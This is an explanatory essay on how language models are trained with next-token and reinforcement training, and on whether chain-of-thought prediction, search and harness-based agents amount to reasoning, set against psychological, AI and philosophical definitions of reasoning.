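# What counts as reasoning in AI systems: chained prediction, search, and the limits of next-token training

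## What does a language model do, and how is it trained?

A language model is a computer program that takes text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Since about 2022, these models have solved harder and harder problems that people solve by reasoning, from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. Researchers disagree about how to describe what happens when the models solve these problems, but they disagree much less about how the models are built and trained.

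### Tokens, probabilities and weights

The pieces of text are tokens: short words, fragments of longer words, digits, punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, commonly around a hundred thousand. The program converts its input into tokens and the tokens into lists of numbers, and sends these through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models use the transformer design, in which the numbers for each token draw on the numbers for the tokens before it. The last layer yields one score *s* for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

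p(token *i* | text so far) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

An exponential is always positive, so every token gets some probability, however small. In an example from Anji Liu's university tutorial *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a prompt about the capital of France gives Paris a probability of 0.71, Lyon 0.06, Nice 0.04 and London 0.03. All other tokens share the remaining 0.16.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers by which its layers multiply their inputs, and they store whatever the model has retained from training. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them to compute each token, according to the company's *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

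### Next-token training

Before training, the weights are random and the probabilities are worthless. Next-token training, which most of the literature calls pretraining, corrects them against a very large body of existing text. The training program feeds in a passage, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −ln p(true next token | text so far)

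If the passage continues with "Paris", to which the model gave a probability of 0.71, the loss is −ln 0.71, or about 0.34. If it continued with "Lyon" instead (it might be quoting a pupil's wrong answer), the loss would be −ln 0.06, or about 2.81. The loss is zero only when the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1. The training program then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. If that raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.80, the loss on the same passage drops to 0.22.

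The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.36, and their losses of 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11 add up to 1.02, which is −ln 0.36. Lowering the total loss therefore means raising the probability of the training text as a whole. The loss measures how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true.

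This stage produces a base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base, for example, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including much mathematics and computer code. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so even a base model may have learned some of its behavior from other AI systems. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies usually tune the base model next, first on example questions and answers and then on human preferences. This tuning turns a program that continues documents into one that answers requests.

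### Generating text one token at a time

To produce text, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the input, and runs the model again on the longer input. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end. A five-hundred-token answer takes five hundred rounds, and in each one the model processes its earlier output like any other input text.

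Because of the random draw, the same prompt can lead to different answers. In Anji Liu's example, the prompt "2 + 2 =" produces 4 on two runs and 22 on another. Operators can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax step. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the tokens that were already likely. At the extreme, greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Some randomness is useful, because a second attempt can't help if the model always gives the same answer.

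### Chain of thought

Under direct prompting, a language model has to give its answer straight away. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google instead put a few worked examples into the prompt, eight for most tasks, with the intermediate steps written out. The models then wrote their own steps before answering. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples had no steps. When the steps were included, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

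The model's weights were the same for both of those answers. When it produced the final number, its input already included the 3 it had written a few rounds earlier. A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and then reads as input. With a chain of thought, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems, rose from 15.6% to 46.9%, according to figures that Plaat and colleagues reproduce.

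Wei and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the gain. To check whether the model merely benefited from extra computation, they had it write a row of dots in place of the steps. They also moved the reasoning to after the answer, to check whether the steps only helped the model recall relevant knowledge. Both variants did about as well as ordinary prompting, which suggests that the content of the steps matters and that the steps have to come before the answer. At the time, the method helped only models with around 100 billion weights, and smaller ones wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

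The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) cites the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues as a forerunner of this idea. Scratchpads held intermediate computations, mostly for tasks involving programs. Nye and colleagues tried them both with further training and with only a few examples in the prompt. Wei and colleagues wrote the steps in ordinary language and tested them on a broader range of tasks: arithmetic, common-sense questions and symbol manipulation.

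### Reinforcement training

Prompting can only draw out chains of thought that the weights already make fairly likely, but reinforcement training changes the weights, using the model's own attempts. OpenAI brought this approach to wide attention on 12 September 2024 with its model o1. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement training and with more computation used for each answer. OpenAI did not publish the training procedure, and it showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought.

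DeepSeek published a full training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. The simplest version starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base and produces a model named R1-Zero. Each training step works as follows.

1. The program takes 32 questions with checkable answers and has the current model write 16 separate attempts at each, 512 in all. An attempt may run to 32,768 tokens, a limit that DeepSeek later doubled.
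2. An automatic check marks every attempt. It compares the final number with the known answer, or runs the submitted code on test cases. A further reward goes to attempts that keep their reasoning in a marked-off section. Nobody grades the reasoning itself.
3. For each question, the program compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rewards of the other attempts. The result, the advantage, is *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.
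4. It adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become likelier and those with a negative advantage less likely. Two brakes keep the change small: a cap on how far one update can profit from shifting any attempt's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

If 4 of the 16 attempts at a question are correct and get a reward of 1 each, and the other 12 get 0 (leaving the formatting reward aside), the mean reward is 0.25. A correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7, and a wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and the question has no effect on the weights. The loop can therefore only start from a model that already gets some of the questions right some of the time, and the *Nature* paper attributes that ability to the mathematics and code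 in the base model's training text. Researchers have tested at length whether the loop does more than pick out what the base model could already write, with conflicting results.

The update in reinforcement training is similar to the one in next-token training. Both adjust the log-probability of a sequence of tokens. Next-token training raises it for existing text and gives all of that text the same weight. Reinforcement training adjusts it for text the model has just written, in proportion to the advantage, so a negative advantage lowers it.

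DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single attempt per problem. Its answers also grew much longer, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became common in them, typically just before the model went back over an earlier step. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the longer answers to the training alone. That is mostly fair, but both length and accuracy jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the length limit. R1-Zero's answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek put the released model, R1, through further rounds of tuning on example answers and more reinforcement training.

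### What changes during use

A language model's weights stay fixed after training. Plaat and colleagues state that using the model does not change them, even during in-context learning, where it picks up a task from examples in its prompt. After an hour of work on one user's problem, the model has the same weights as before the first question, and those weights also serve all its other users.

Two things do change: the text in the context window and the activations. The context window is the maximum stretch of text that the model can take as input at once. It holds the instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and everything the model has written so far, including its chain of thought. Activations are the numbers that the layers produce as they process that text. They differ for every input and can carry a good deal of intermediate computation, but the weights and the text determine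 them completely. If the text and its activations are deleted, nothing of the exchange remains in the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore describes the bare model as "a stateless text-completion engine". A company may collect transcripts and train a later model on them, but that is another training phase.

### Agents and the harness

The long-running systems of 2026 work within the same restriction. An agent is a model that ordinary software, known as the harness, calls repeatedly. The harness passes the model's requests to the outside world and returns the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) lists four things a harness must have: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a way to manage what enters and leaves the context window; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the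 model follows instructions.

The appendix to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a typical cycle. The harness assembles the context from its instructions and the history, then calls the model. If the output is a tool call, such as a command to run or a phrase to search for, the harness carries it out and appends the result to the context. If the output is a finished piece of work, the loop stops. When the accumulated text passes a set threshold, the harness compacts it before the next call. The model can't use details lost in compaction unless the harness has saved them to a file and later puts them back into the context. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described coding runs of several hours in which written notes carry the state of the work from one session to the next.

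Tool use became part of the chain of thought in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which could search the web or run Python code partway through their reasoning (OpenAI system card, 2025). Runs have since become much longer. Shurui Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a Stanford mathematician's account of agents he helped build, reports a correct proof in algebraic groups after 44 minutes, a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry after 20 hours, and a solution to a problem in combinatorics after about five days. The 44-minute proof came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in a harness that alternates between generating and verifying proofs. GPT-5.5 Pro had given a wrong proof without that harness. Liu chose the examples, and a harness that calls its model for hours gets many more attempts than a single query, so it is unclear from this comparison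 how much of the gain comes from the harness's design and how much from the extra computation. Still, it is a common finding that a harness can improve results with the same model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, attributes this to the harness's control over what the model receives and what happens to its output.

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about whether the process is reasoning. Anji Liu defines reasoning as inserting intermediate steps that compose reusable operations. A chain of thought can easily meet that definition, but stricter definitions require more. Researchers also disagree about whether the process can produce anything new, given that the weights are first fitted to existing text and reinforcement training rewards only what an automatic check can recognise. Even those who agree that the process is reasoning and can produce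 something new disagree about what is missing, in particular whether a larger context window and better notes can make up for weights that don't change while the model works on a problem.

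## What do people mean by reasoning?

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists defined reasoning long before anyone applied the word to language models. Their definitions agree on easy cases, such as a person working through a proof, but differ on calculators, chess programs, snap judgments and language models. Much of the dispute over whether language models reason therefore depends on which definition a writer is using.

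### Running a small model of the world

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik started from the fact that thought can predict events. For example, an engineer can work out whether a bridge will bear a train before anyone builds the bridge. In Craik's account, the engineer translates the situation into symbols such as words or numbers, works from those symbols to other symbols, and translates the result back into a claim about the real bridge. To model the bridge, the symbols need only share its "relation-structure", meaning that the parts of the model affect one another as the bridge's parts do in the respects that matter. One of Craik's examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but adds up oscillations so that its output rises and falls with the tide.

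Shipbuilders tested the design of the *Queen Mary* on a model in a tank because such trials are cheap. Craik suggested that the nervous system works on the same principle. An animal with a "small-scale model" of its surroundings and its own possible actions can try out alternatives, pick the best, and react to a danger before it arrives. Craik offered this as a hypothesis and called the physiological evidence scanty. He thought calculating machines and anti-aircraft predictors had this ability too.

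Philip Johnson-Laird's *Mental models and human reasoning* (2010) describes a psychological theory of reasoning that makes testable predictions. The rival theory was that people have formal rules of logic in their heads. Johnson-Laird objected that logic doesn't explain which conclusions people draw, because infinitely many follow from any premises and most of them are silly. For example, "I will be able to retire" implies "I will be able to retire and I will be able to retire." On his theory, people imagine the possibilities that fit the premises and look for something new that holds in all of them. They check a conclusion by looking for a counterexample, a possibility where the premises hold and the conclusion fails.

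People often accept a conclusion without checking for counterexamples. When told that Al is a blood relative of Ben and Ben is a blood relative of Cath, many people answer that Al must be a blood relative of Cath, because they picture a single line of descent. But Al and Cath could be Ben's parents, who need not be related by blood.

The theory predicts that an inference gets harder as the number of possibilities grows, and Johnson-Laird reports experiments that support this. In one problem, either Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta, but not both, and either Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia, but not both. These premises leave two possibilities. Just over 20% of participants from the general public drew an accurate conclusion from pairs like this, compared with about 75% of Princeton students. Dropping "but not both" leaves five possibilities, and the figures fall to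 under 5% and under 30%. The most common answers fitted only one of the possibilities. Johnson-Laird attributes the difficulty to the limits of working memory, the capacity to hold a small amount of current information, update it and act on it during a task. In his account, quick intuitive reasoning doesn't hold intermediate conclusions in working memory, so it can't build on them. When people are told that Anne loves Beth and that everyone loves anyone who loves someone, most see that everyone loves Anne. Few see that Charles must therefore love Diana, because they would have to apply the second premise again to the conclusion they just reached.

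### Searching among alternatives

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote some of the earliest AI programs in the 1950s. Their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, defined a problem by a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. Someone has a problem when they know the test but their generator doesn't immediately produce something that passes it. The generator works in a problem space, a set of situations that includes the starting point and the goal, and its moves turn one situation into another. Solving the problem means generating and modifying candidates until one passes.

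Search is difficult because there are so many candidates. If each situation allows *B* moves, there are *B*ᴰ lines of play to a depth of *D*. With 30 moves per position, looking four moves ahead gives 810,000 lines. Newell and Simon therefore held that intelligence lies in choosing well what to generate next. To solve AX + B = CX + D, for example, a program could try random numbers in the equation. A better program compares the equation with the form of a solution, X = something, and removes the differences by subtracting CX and B from both sides and dividing by A − C. It follows one branch at each step and makes no errors. Newell and Simon still counted this as search, and concluded that the amount of searching a system does doesn't measure its intelligence.

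They also thought brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with a very large search.

### Prediction plus search

Craik had much to say about prediction and little about where the alternatives come from. Newell and Simon had the opposite emphasis, partly because in algebra and chess the rules settle exactly what each move leads to. Bridges and other people are less obliging. The two accounts fit together, and the combination has four parts:

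- A **predictor** *P* takes a situation *s* and a step *a* and returns what would follow, *s′* = *P*(*s*, *a*). This is what-if prediction.
- A **generator** *G* proposes the steps worth considering in *s*.
- An **evaluator** *V* scores a predicted situation, or a whole line of steps.
- A **stopping rule** determines when to quit looking and commit to an answer.

With one step of lookahead, the system picks the *a* in *G*(*s*) with the highest *V*(*P*(*s*, *a*)). Chaining feeds a predicted situation back into the predictor, so two steps give *P*(*P*(*s*, *a*₁), *a*₂). Search, in a stricter sense than Newell and Simon's, means generating several possible continuations, evaluating them, and using the evaluations to decide which to drop and which to resume. The algebra program chains predictions but does not search in this sense.

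Suppose an engineer needs a beam that carries 100 tonnes and has three designs to check, with predicted limits of 80, 120 and 150 tonnes. If the engineer stops at the first adequate design, they take the second and never learn whether the third is cheaper. If their predictions are bad, the beam may break however many designs they compare. Predicting the limits and comparing the designs can each fail separately, and doing more of one doesn't necessarily make up for a fault in the other.

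To predict the effects of actions, a predictor must also distinguish observing something from making it happen. Léon Bottou's *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning* (2011) illustrates this with umbrellas. If people are carrying open umbrellas, it is very probably raining, but banning umbrellas won't stop the rain. The mathematics of causation, which Bottou takes from Judea Pearl, separates the two cases. P(X | Y = y) is the probability of X when someone *observes* that Y has the value y, and P(X | do(Y = y)) is the probability of X when someone *makes* Y take that value. Predicting what an action would do requires the second quantity, but a system trained only on observations may have learned only the first. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes a related criticism of language models.

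Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has a similar account. He describes reasoning as choosing actions by optimising over the predictions of a world model, a component that predicts how a situation will change if the system acts. The system looks for the actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that give the lowest total cost over the situations *s*₁ = *P*(*s*₀, *a*₁), *s*₂ = *P*(*s*₁, *a*₂), and so on. The world model is the predictor and the cost is the evaluator, but the generator can be quite different. If the predictor and the cost are smooth functions, the system can start from one rough plan and gradually adjust it to lower the cost, much as training adjusts weights, without ever listing alternatives.

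### Does expert reasoning involve search?

*Reasoning is not search*, a chess player's essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against the search half of this picture with an online game the author won. The author was behind in material and short of time. A bishop and another piece were aimed at the pawn on g2, in front of the white king, but the author's own rook on d5 blocked the bishop. The rook had to move immediately because White was about to close the line to the king by playing a bishop to g3. Most rook moves failed because White could give check with the queen on h3 and then play the bishop to g3. Three moves avoided this, but one of them still let White escape by giving up the queen for a rook and a bishop. The author chose another, which sacrificed the rook. A run of checks followed. At one point only the capture on f2 worked, since any other check would have let White block with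 the pawn there. Later, only a rook move to g4 worked, because it cut the white queen off from the square where White needed to block. Mate came two moves later.

The author was struck by how little "tree search" this took. By the author's account, the reasoning consisted of finding constraints (the line must stay open, the queen must not reach that square) and then finding moves that satisfied them. Constraints can also come from outside the board, such as the time left on the clock. The essay quotes Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, which reports that algorithms for constraint problems can often handle problems orders of magnitude larger than general search algorithms can.

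A commenter replied that chess programs do something similar. They use alpha-beta pruning, which skips any line that can no longer affect the choice of move, and good guesses about which moves to try first leave little of the tree to search. But with 30 moves per position and a depth of eight, there are about 656 billion lines, and alpha-beta with a perfect ordering still has to examine about 1.6 million of them. Newell and Simon reported that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches. Alpha-beta pruning can't account for so small a number, and the essay's author, who had programmed it, answered that it doesn't compare with what people do.

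A better reply is that recognising a constraint is a learned form of pruning. A strong player has seen many attacks fail because a line closed, so the thought "keep it open" comes from memory and removes most moves before the player considers any of them. Newell and Simon gave this explanation in 1975, saying that grandmasters search few branches because the process that proposes moves is already selective. The explanation also fits the game, where the author knew that most rook moves were bad because each allowed a particular queen check, which is a what-if prediction. The essay rejects several other moves by giving the reply that would have refuted each one, so the author did search, though only a little.

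The reply is weaker where the constraint is new. The author answered the commenter that people use structure that is specific to a problem and "potentially new and unique", and a habit learned from earlier games can't fully explain a constraint that someone works out for the first time. The four-part statement places such constraints in the generator but doesn't explain how a generator produces them. Newell and Simon admitted the same gap, saying that how a system builds a suitable problem space and move generators was an unsolved question.

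The evidence on both sides is thin because it rests on one player's recollection of one game. Bottou observed that people can reach conclusions through mostly unconscious processes and justify them with logical arguments afterwards, so the player may have considered and discarded lines without noticing. One could test the learned-pruning reply by giving strong players positions under altered rules, where their habits mislead them. They should have to consider many more lines if their selectivity is mostly memory, but only a few more if they can construct constraints on the spot. As it stands, the objection seriously weakens the idea that reasoning is large-scale tree search. It weakens the prediction-plus-search view much less, because that view can attribute most of the player's success to the generator.

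### A wide definition and a strict one

Bottou proposed that reasoning is "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". "Algebraically" means by rules for combining pieces, which can be trained programs as well as statements. In one of his examples, a designer wants a system that names the person in a photograph but has few labelled photographs. Pairs of faces are easy to collect, because two faces in the same picture usually belong to different people and faces in successive video frames usually belong to the same person. The designer uses these pairs to train one module that turns a face into a compact description and another that compares two descriptions. The designer then joins the first module to a new one that outputs names, which needs far fewer labelled photographs. Bottou considers this joining a rudimentary form of reasoning, on a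 continuum with logical proof.

His list of reasoning systems includes first-order logic, Newtonian mechanics, putting oneself in another person's shoes, and astrology, which qualifies because it has rules of combination, even though its predictions are useless. The definition helps keep people from equating reasoning with formal logic. It is less useful for deciding whether language models reason, because almost anything that combines what it has learned meets it. Recent surveys use definitions that are about as broad. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, take human reasoning to be drawing conclusions and making decisions from available knowledge. They judge models by their outputs and leave open whether the process inside resembles a human one.

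The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2014) set a much stricter standard for reasoning, which he treated as something a person does with beliefs. His "Taking Condition", as Smithies quotes it in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, requires that the thinker take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion "because of that fact". The standard example, which Wright (2012) discusses, has two premises: it rained last night, and if it rained last night then the streets are wet. Someone who concludes from these that the streets are wet has made an inference. Someone who came to believe it because of a blow to the head has not, even if they also held both premises. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, is explicitly about the psychological passage from one belief to another, whether or not it is justified, so an argument printed on a page is not an inference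 in this sense.

One objection to the condition is that if taking the premises to support the conclusion is itself a belief, the thinker seems to need a further inference to get from that belief to the conclusion, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll dramatised this regress in 1895 in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Smithies argues that the condition, even if coherent, can't explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily gain by inference, and that an account of inference can do without it. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes that a theory of inference should instead explain an analogue of Moore's paradox. It is absurd to assert "it is raining, but I don't believe it", and it seems similarly absurd to reason "it rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so".

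Quick inferences are an awkward case for the condition. Boghossian says that in the rain example the conclusion arrives immediately. The reasoner doesn't explicitly ask whether the premises support it and apparently doesn't take them to support anything, although an adult could form such thoughts. If that is right, the strict definition either excludes many everyday inferences or has to allow a kind of taking that nobody notices.

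The second half of the condition, the word "because", is easier to apply to machines. An experimenter can alter or remove a model's written steps to check whether they cause its answer. Wei and colleagues ran a test of this sort when they replaced a model's steps with dots. The first half is harder to apply because people don't agree on what it would mean for a program to take one thing as support for another.

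### Two sceptical papers

Most scepticism about language models relies on a strict definition of reasoning. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, surveys definitions and finds that most describe reasoning as thinking logically and systematically. He argues that language models don't fit this description. He treats a model as a Markov kernel, a function whose output probabilities depend only on the text in the context window, and says that nothing in next-token training forces this function to respect logic. In his view, what looks like reasoning is a regularity that the function learned from the training data.

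Højer offers two measures for such regularities. The first is the probability that the model gives to the correct conclusion of a rule of inference. Given that it rained, and that if it rained then the streets are wet, a model that gives "wet" a probability of 0.97 falls short of the rule by 0.03. The second measure compares the model's output before and after a change that should make no logical difference, such as swapping the order of the premises. If "wet" falls from 0.97 to 0.90 and the remaining probability goes to a single alternative, the two distributions differ by 0.07. The paper reports no measurements but proposes training small models on artificial data with a controlled logical structure. Højer recommends replacing the word "reasoning" with "inference", which in machine learning usually just means prediction.

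The Markov description is correct but proves little. The context can run to many thousands of tokens, and an ordinary computer with a fixed amount of memory is also a Markov process, yet it can run a program that checks proofs. The lack of any guarantee is a stronger point, but people don't offer one either. In an experiment that Johnson-Laird describes, participants read that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant are gourmets and that some of the gourmets are wine-drinkers. Most of them concluded that some of the Frenchmen are wine-drinkers, which doesn't follow. When the experimenters changed "wine-drinkers" to "Italians" and kept the same logical form, very few participants drew the matching conclusion, because it was absurd. So people also violate logic by Højer's second measure, and if that rules out reasoning, it rules out most human reasoning. His argument about the training objective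 also applies better to next-token training than to reinforcement training, which rewards correct answers, though not valid steps.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, focus on abduction, reasoning from an effect to a possible cause, such as inferring from a wet lawn that it may have rained. A stronger form, inference to the best explanation, compares several possible causes and accepts the best. They argue that a language model has "a stochastic core and an abductive appearance". In their view, it has learned from a huge number of human explanations and produces text that resembles them. In their example, a user writes that Alice found Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor next to a spilt cup of coffee. The model's reply offers two explanations, that Bob slipped or that he fainted, and ranks slipping as more plausible. Floridi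 and colleagues argue that this reply follows a familiar story pattern and that the model cannot find out which explanation is true.

In terms of the four parts, they think the model has a generator but no working evaluator. In their vocabulary, it covers discovery, in which people come up with hypotheses, but not justification, in which people test them. This is an interesting factual claim, but their replies to objections are more uneven. One objection is that models sometimes beat people on reasoning tests. They answer that the models may have met many similar examples in training and would fail on a puzzle with an unfamiliar twist, which can be tested. Another objection is that newer models write hidden reasoning before they answer. They reply that these are still token-completion models using hidden text as a scratchpad, which is true but doesn't show that the scratchpad can't hold an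 evaluation. They add that if a future model did include an "abduction engine", this would only support their view, since it would show that the engine had been missing. It is hard to say what result from a newer model could count against them on that point.

### The accounts applied to five cases

| Account | Calculator | Chess engine | One forward pass of a language model | Reinforcement-trained model with a chain of thought | Grandmaster's instant move |
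|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a small model | Yes, for quantities | Yes, for the game | Only if the activations mirror the situation | Same condition, with written text as a further medium | Yes, from a single model |
| Search in a problem space | No, or a limiting case with one branch | Yes | None visible | Yes, if it drops and resumes lines | Limiting case: the generator is very selective |
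| Taking premises to support a conclusion | No | No | No, on most readings | Disputed | Doubtful |
| Manipulating acquired knowledge | Yes, if built-in rules count as acquired | Yes | Yes, if the question is new | Yes | Yes |
| Optimising over a world model | No | Yes, with the rules as world model | No | Partly, if it compares outcomes in text | No |
| Prediction plus search | Predictor only | All four parts | Predictor of text, with ranked next tokens | All four parts possible | Mostly generator |

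A forward pass is a single run of the model to predict one next token. If reasoning means prediction plus search, the ranked tokens resemble a generator's proposals, but the model ranks them by how likely they are to come next in text, which may not match how good they are as steps.

Some of the differences between rows are purely verbal. Everyone agrees on what a calculator does, and Craik and Boghossian differ only on whether to call it reasoning. The grandmaster's move is similar, at least once it is clear how many lines the player considered. Højer's proposal to speak of "inference" is also partly a matter of vocabulary, and it risks confusion. For Boghossian "inference" is the more demanding word, so he and Højer could mean nearly opposite things by it.

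Most of the factual disagreements are in the column for the reinforcement-trained model. People disagree about whether it generates several candidate lines, drops the bad ones and returns to earlier ones, or writes a single line in a style that sounds like deliberation. They also disagree about whether it can tell its good candidates from its bad ones, whether its written steps cause its answer, whether the answer survives rewording that preserves the logic, and whether its activations track the situation the text describes. People who answer these questions differently expect different experimental results, whichever definition of reasoning they prefer.

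Boghossian's condition is harder to apply to AI models. No experiment can show whether a model takes its premises to support its conclusion until someone specifies what would count as "taking" in a system that may not have beliefs. Philosophers haven't settled what counts even for a person who sees rain and expects wet streets.

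## Why can a chain of predictions answer what a single prediction cannot?

Every step in a chain of thought comes from the same weights and prompt as a direct answer, so the chain gives a language model no new information about the world, and it isn't obvious why writing the steps should help. Researchers explain the gain partly by which facts appear together in the training text, and partly by how much sequential computation a model can do before it must produce a token.

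### Linking facts that never appeared together

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) starts from the observation that a text usually covers closely related facts. An encyclopedia article about France names the capital, and an article about Paris describes the city's climate, but the article about France seldom mentions the climate of Paris. Next-token training on both articles therefore gives a model plenty of practice linking France to Paris and Paris to its climate, but very little linking France directly to the climate of Paris. When asked about the climate of France's capital, the model will probably do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris, because it can then make a prediction it has practiced.

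The same idea works with probabilities. Let A mean that the gates of a dam are open, B that the river below floods, and C that the road along the river is closed. Reports about dams mention gates and floods, and traffic news mentions floods and closed roads, but hardly any text mentions gates and roads together. Suppose a model has learned that p(B|A) = 0.9, p(C|B) = 0.8 and p(C|not B) = 0.1. It can get from A to C by adding up the two routes:

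p(C|A) = p(B|A) × p(C|B) + p(not B|A) × p(C|not B) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A single chain of thought follows one of these routes. In about nine runs out of ten, the model writes that the river floods and then gives a closed road a probability of 0.8. In the rest, it writes that the river doesn't flood and gives 0.1. Only the average over many chains approaches 0.73. The formula assumes that the gates affect the road only through the flood. If the police close the road as a precaution whenever the gates open, the true probability is higher, and a chain that considers only the flood will underestimate it.

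To test the idea, Prystawski and colleagues built artificial worlds of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, with 100 random links by which some variables influenced others. Each training sample listed the values of one variable and its near neighbours. The researchers picked 25 strongly related pairs in each world and made sure that no sample contained both members of a pair. For each of ten worlds, they trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples. They gave the model the value of one member of a pair and asked for the probability of the other, either immediately or after it had written values for some intermediate variables. For the estimates with intermediate variables, they averaged ten runs.

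The model's estimates were significantly closer to the true probabilities when it wrote intermediate variables first. Models that chose their own intermediate variables did about as well as those given the ideal ones, but irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help. When the model had to answer immediately about a pair it had never seen together, its estimate stayed close to the overall frequency of the target variable. In the dam example, this is like estimating how often the road is closed without considering the state of the gates.

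Two comparisons support the local explanation. When each sample listed nearly all the variables, writing out intermediate steps made no substantial difference. When the samples grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the model learned the individual links badly, so steps that relied on those links were unreliable. Combining local samples with written steps also reduced the training needed. The model closely matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens, while a model that answered directly needed more than three times as many, even though its samples included the pairs in question.

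The paper also proves that chaining reduces the bias of the estimates in a simple case, a single line of variables where training shows only adjacent pairs. The proof assumes an ideal learner with a penalty that pulls its estimates towards uniform guessing. Worlds of 0s and 1s are very different from ordinary language, so we can't tell from the result how much of the gain on school word problems comes from this effect. The effect plausibly explains at least part of the gain, because the training text must contain 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 many times, but far fewer examples of a cafeteria doing both with its apples.

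### Seeing and doing

The artificial worlds tested only predictions about one variable after observing another. Prystawski and colleagues asked about each pair of variables in both directions, and chaining can work both ways because a closed road is evidence about the gates, just as open gates are evidence about the road. But closing the road won't open the gates. As with the umbrellas, predicting the effect of an action requires Pearl's p(C|do(A)) instead of p(C|A).

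The two are equal if the operators open the gates on a fixed schedule that has nothing to do with the river or the road. In that case the chained figure of 0.73 is a true what-if prediction. But suppose that storms occur on 20% of days, and that the operators open the gates on 80% of stormy days and only 5% of the others. Then 80% of the days with open gates are stormy. Suppose also that with the gates open the river always floods in a storm and floods half the time otherwise. The observed link is the same as before:

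p(B|A) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

If the operators instead open the gates on a day picked at random, the chance of a storm is only 20%:

p(B|do(A)) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

p(C|do(A)) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

A driver who sees the gates open should still put the probability of a closed road at 0.73, but an engineer predicting the effect of a test opening should put it at 0.52. The numbers differ because the storm causes both the open gates and the flood, which makes the gates look more dangerous than they are. A chain of thought can correct for this if it includes the storm as a step and weights each kind of weather by how common it is on all days. If the storm appears nowhere in the data, chaining cannot recover 0.52 from observations of gates, floods and roads. In general, a chained prediction is safe to use as a what-if prediction when each variable affects only the next one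 and no hidden cause affects two of them.

Language models learn from more than passive observations, because people also write about experiments, accidents and repairs. A report of a gate test on a dry day would contain exactly the information the engineer needs. The example shows that a link learned from things appearing together may be the wrong link for a decision, and that a longer chain built on it will repeat the error. It doesn't show that language models can't make what-if predictions. The problem mostly disappears under fixed rules, as in algebra and programming.

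### Sequential work

The computational explanation applies even when the model has learned every link perfectly. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If each step of a calculation needs the previous result, the model can complete only a limited number of steps before it must output a token, however hard the question is. When the model writes down a result, the first layer can use it on the next pass, so the amount of sequential computation the model can do grows with the length of the chain.

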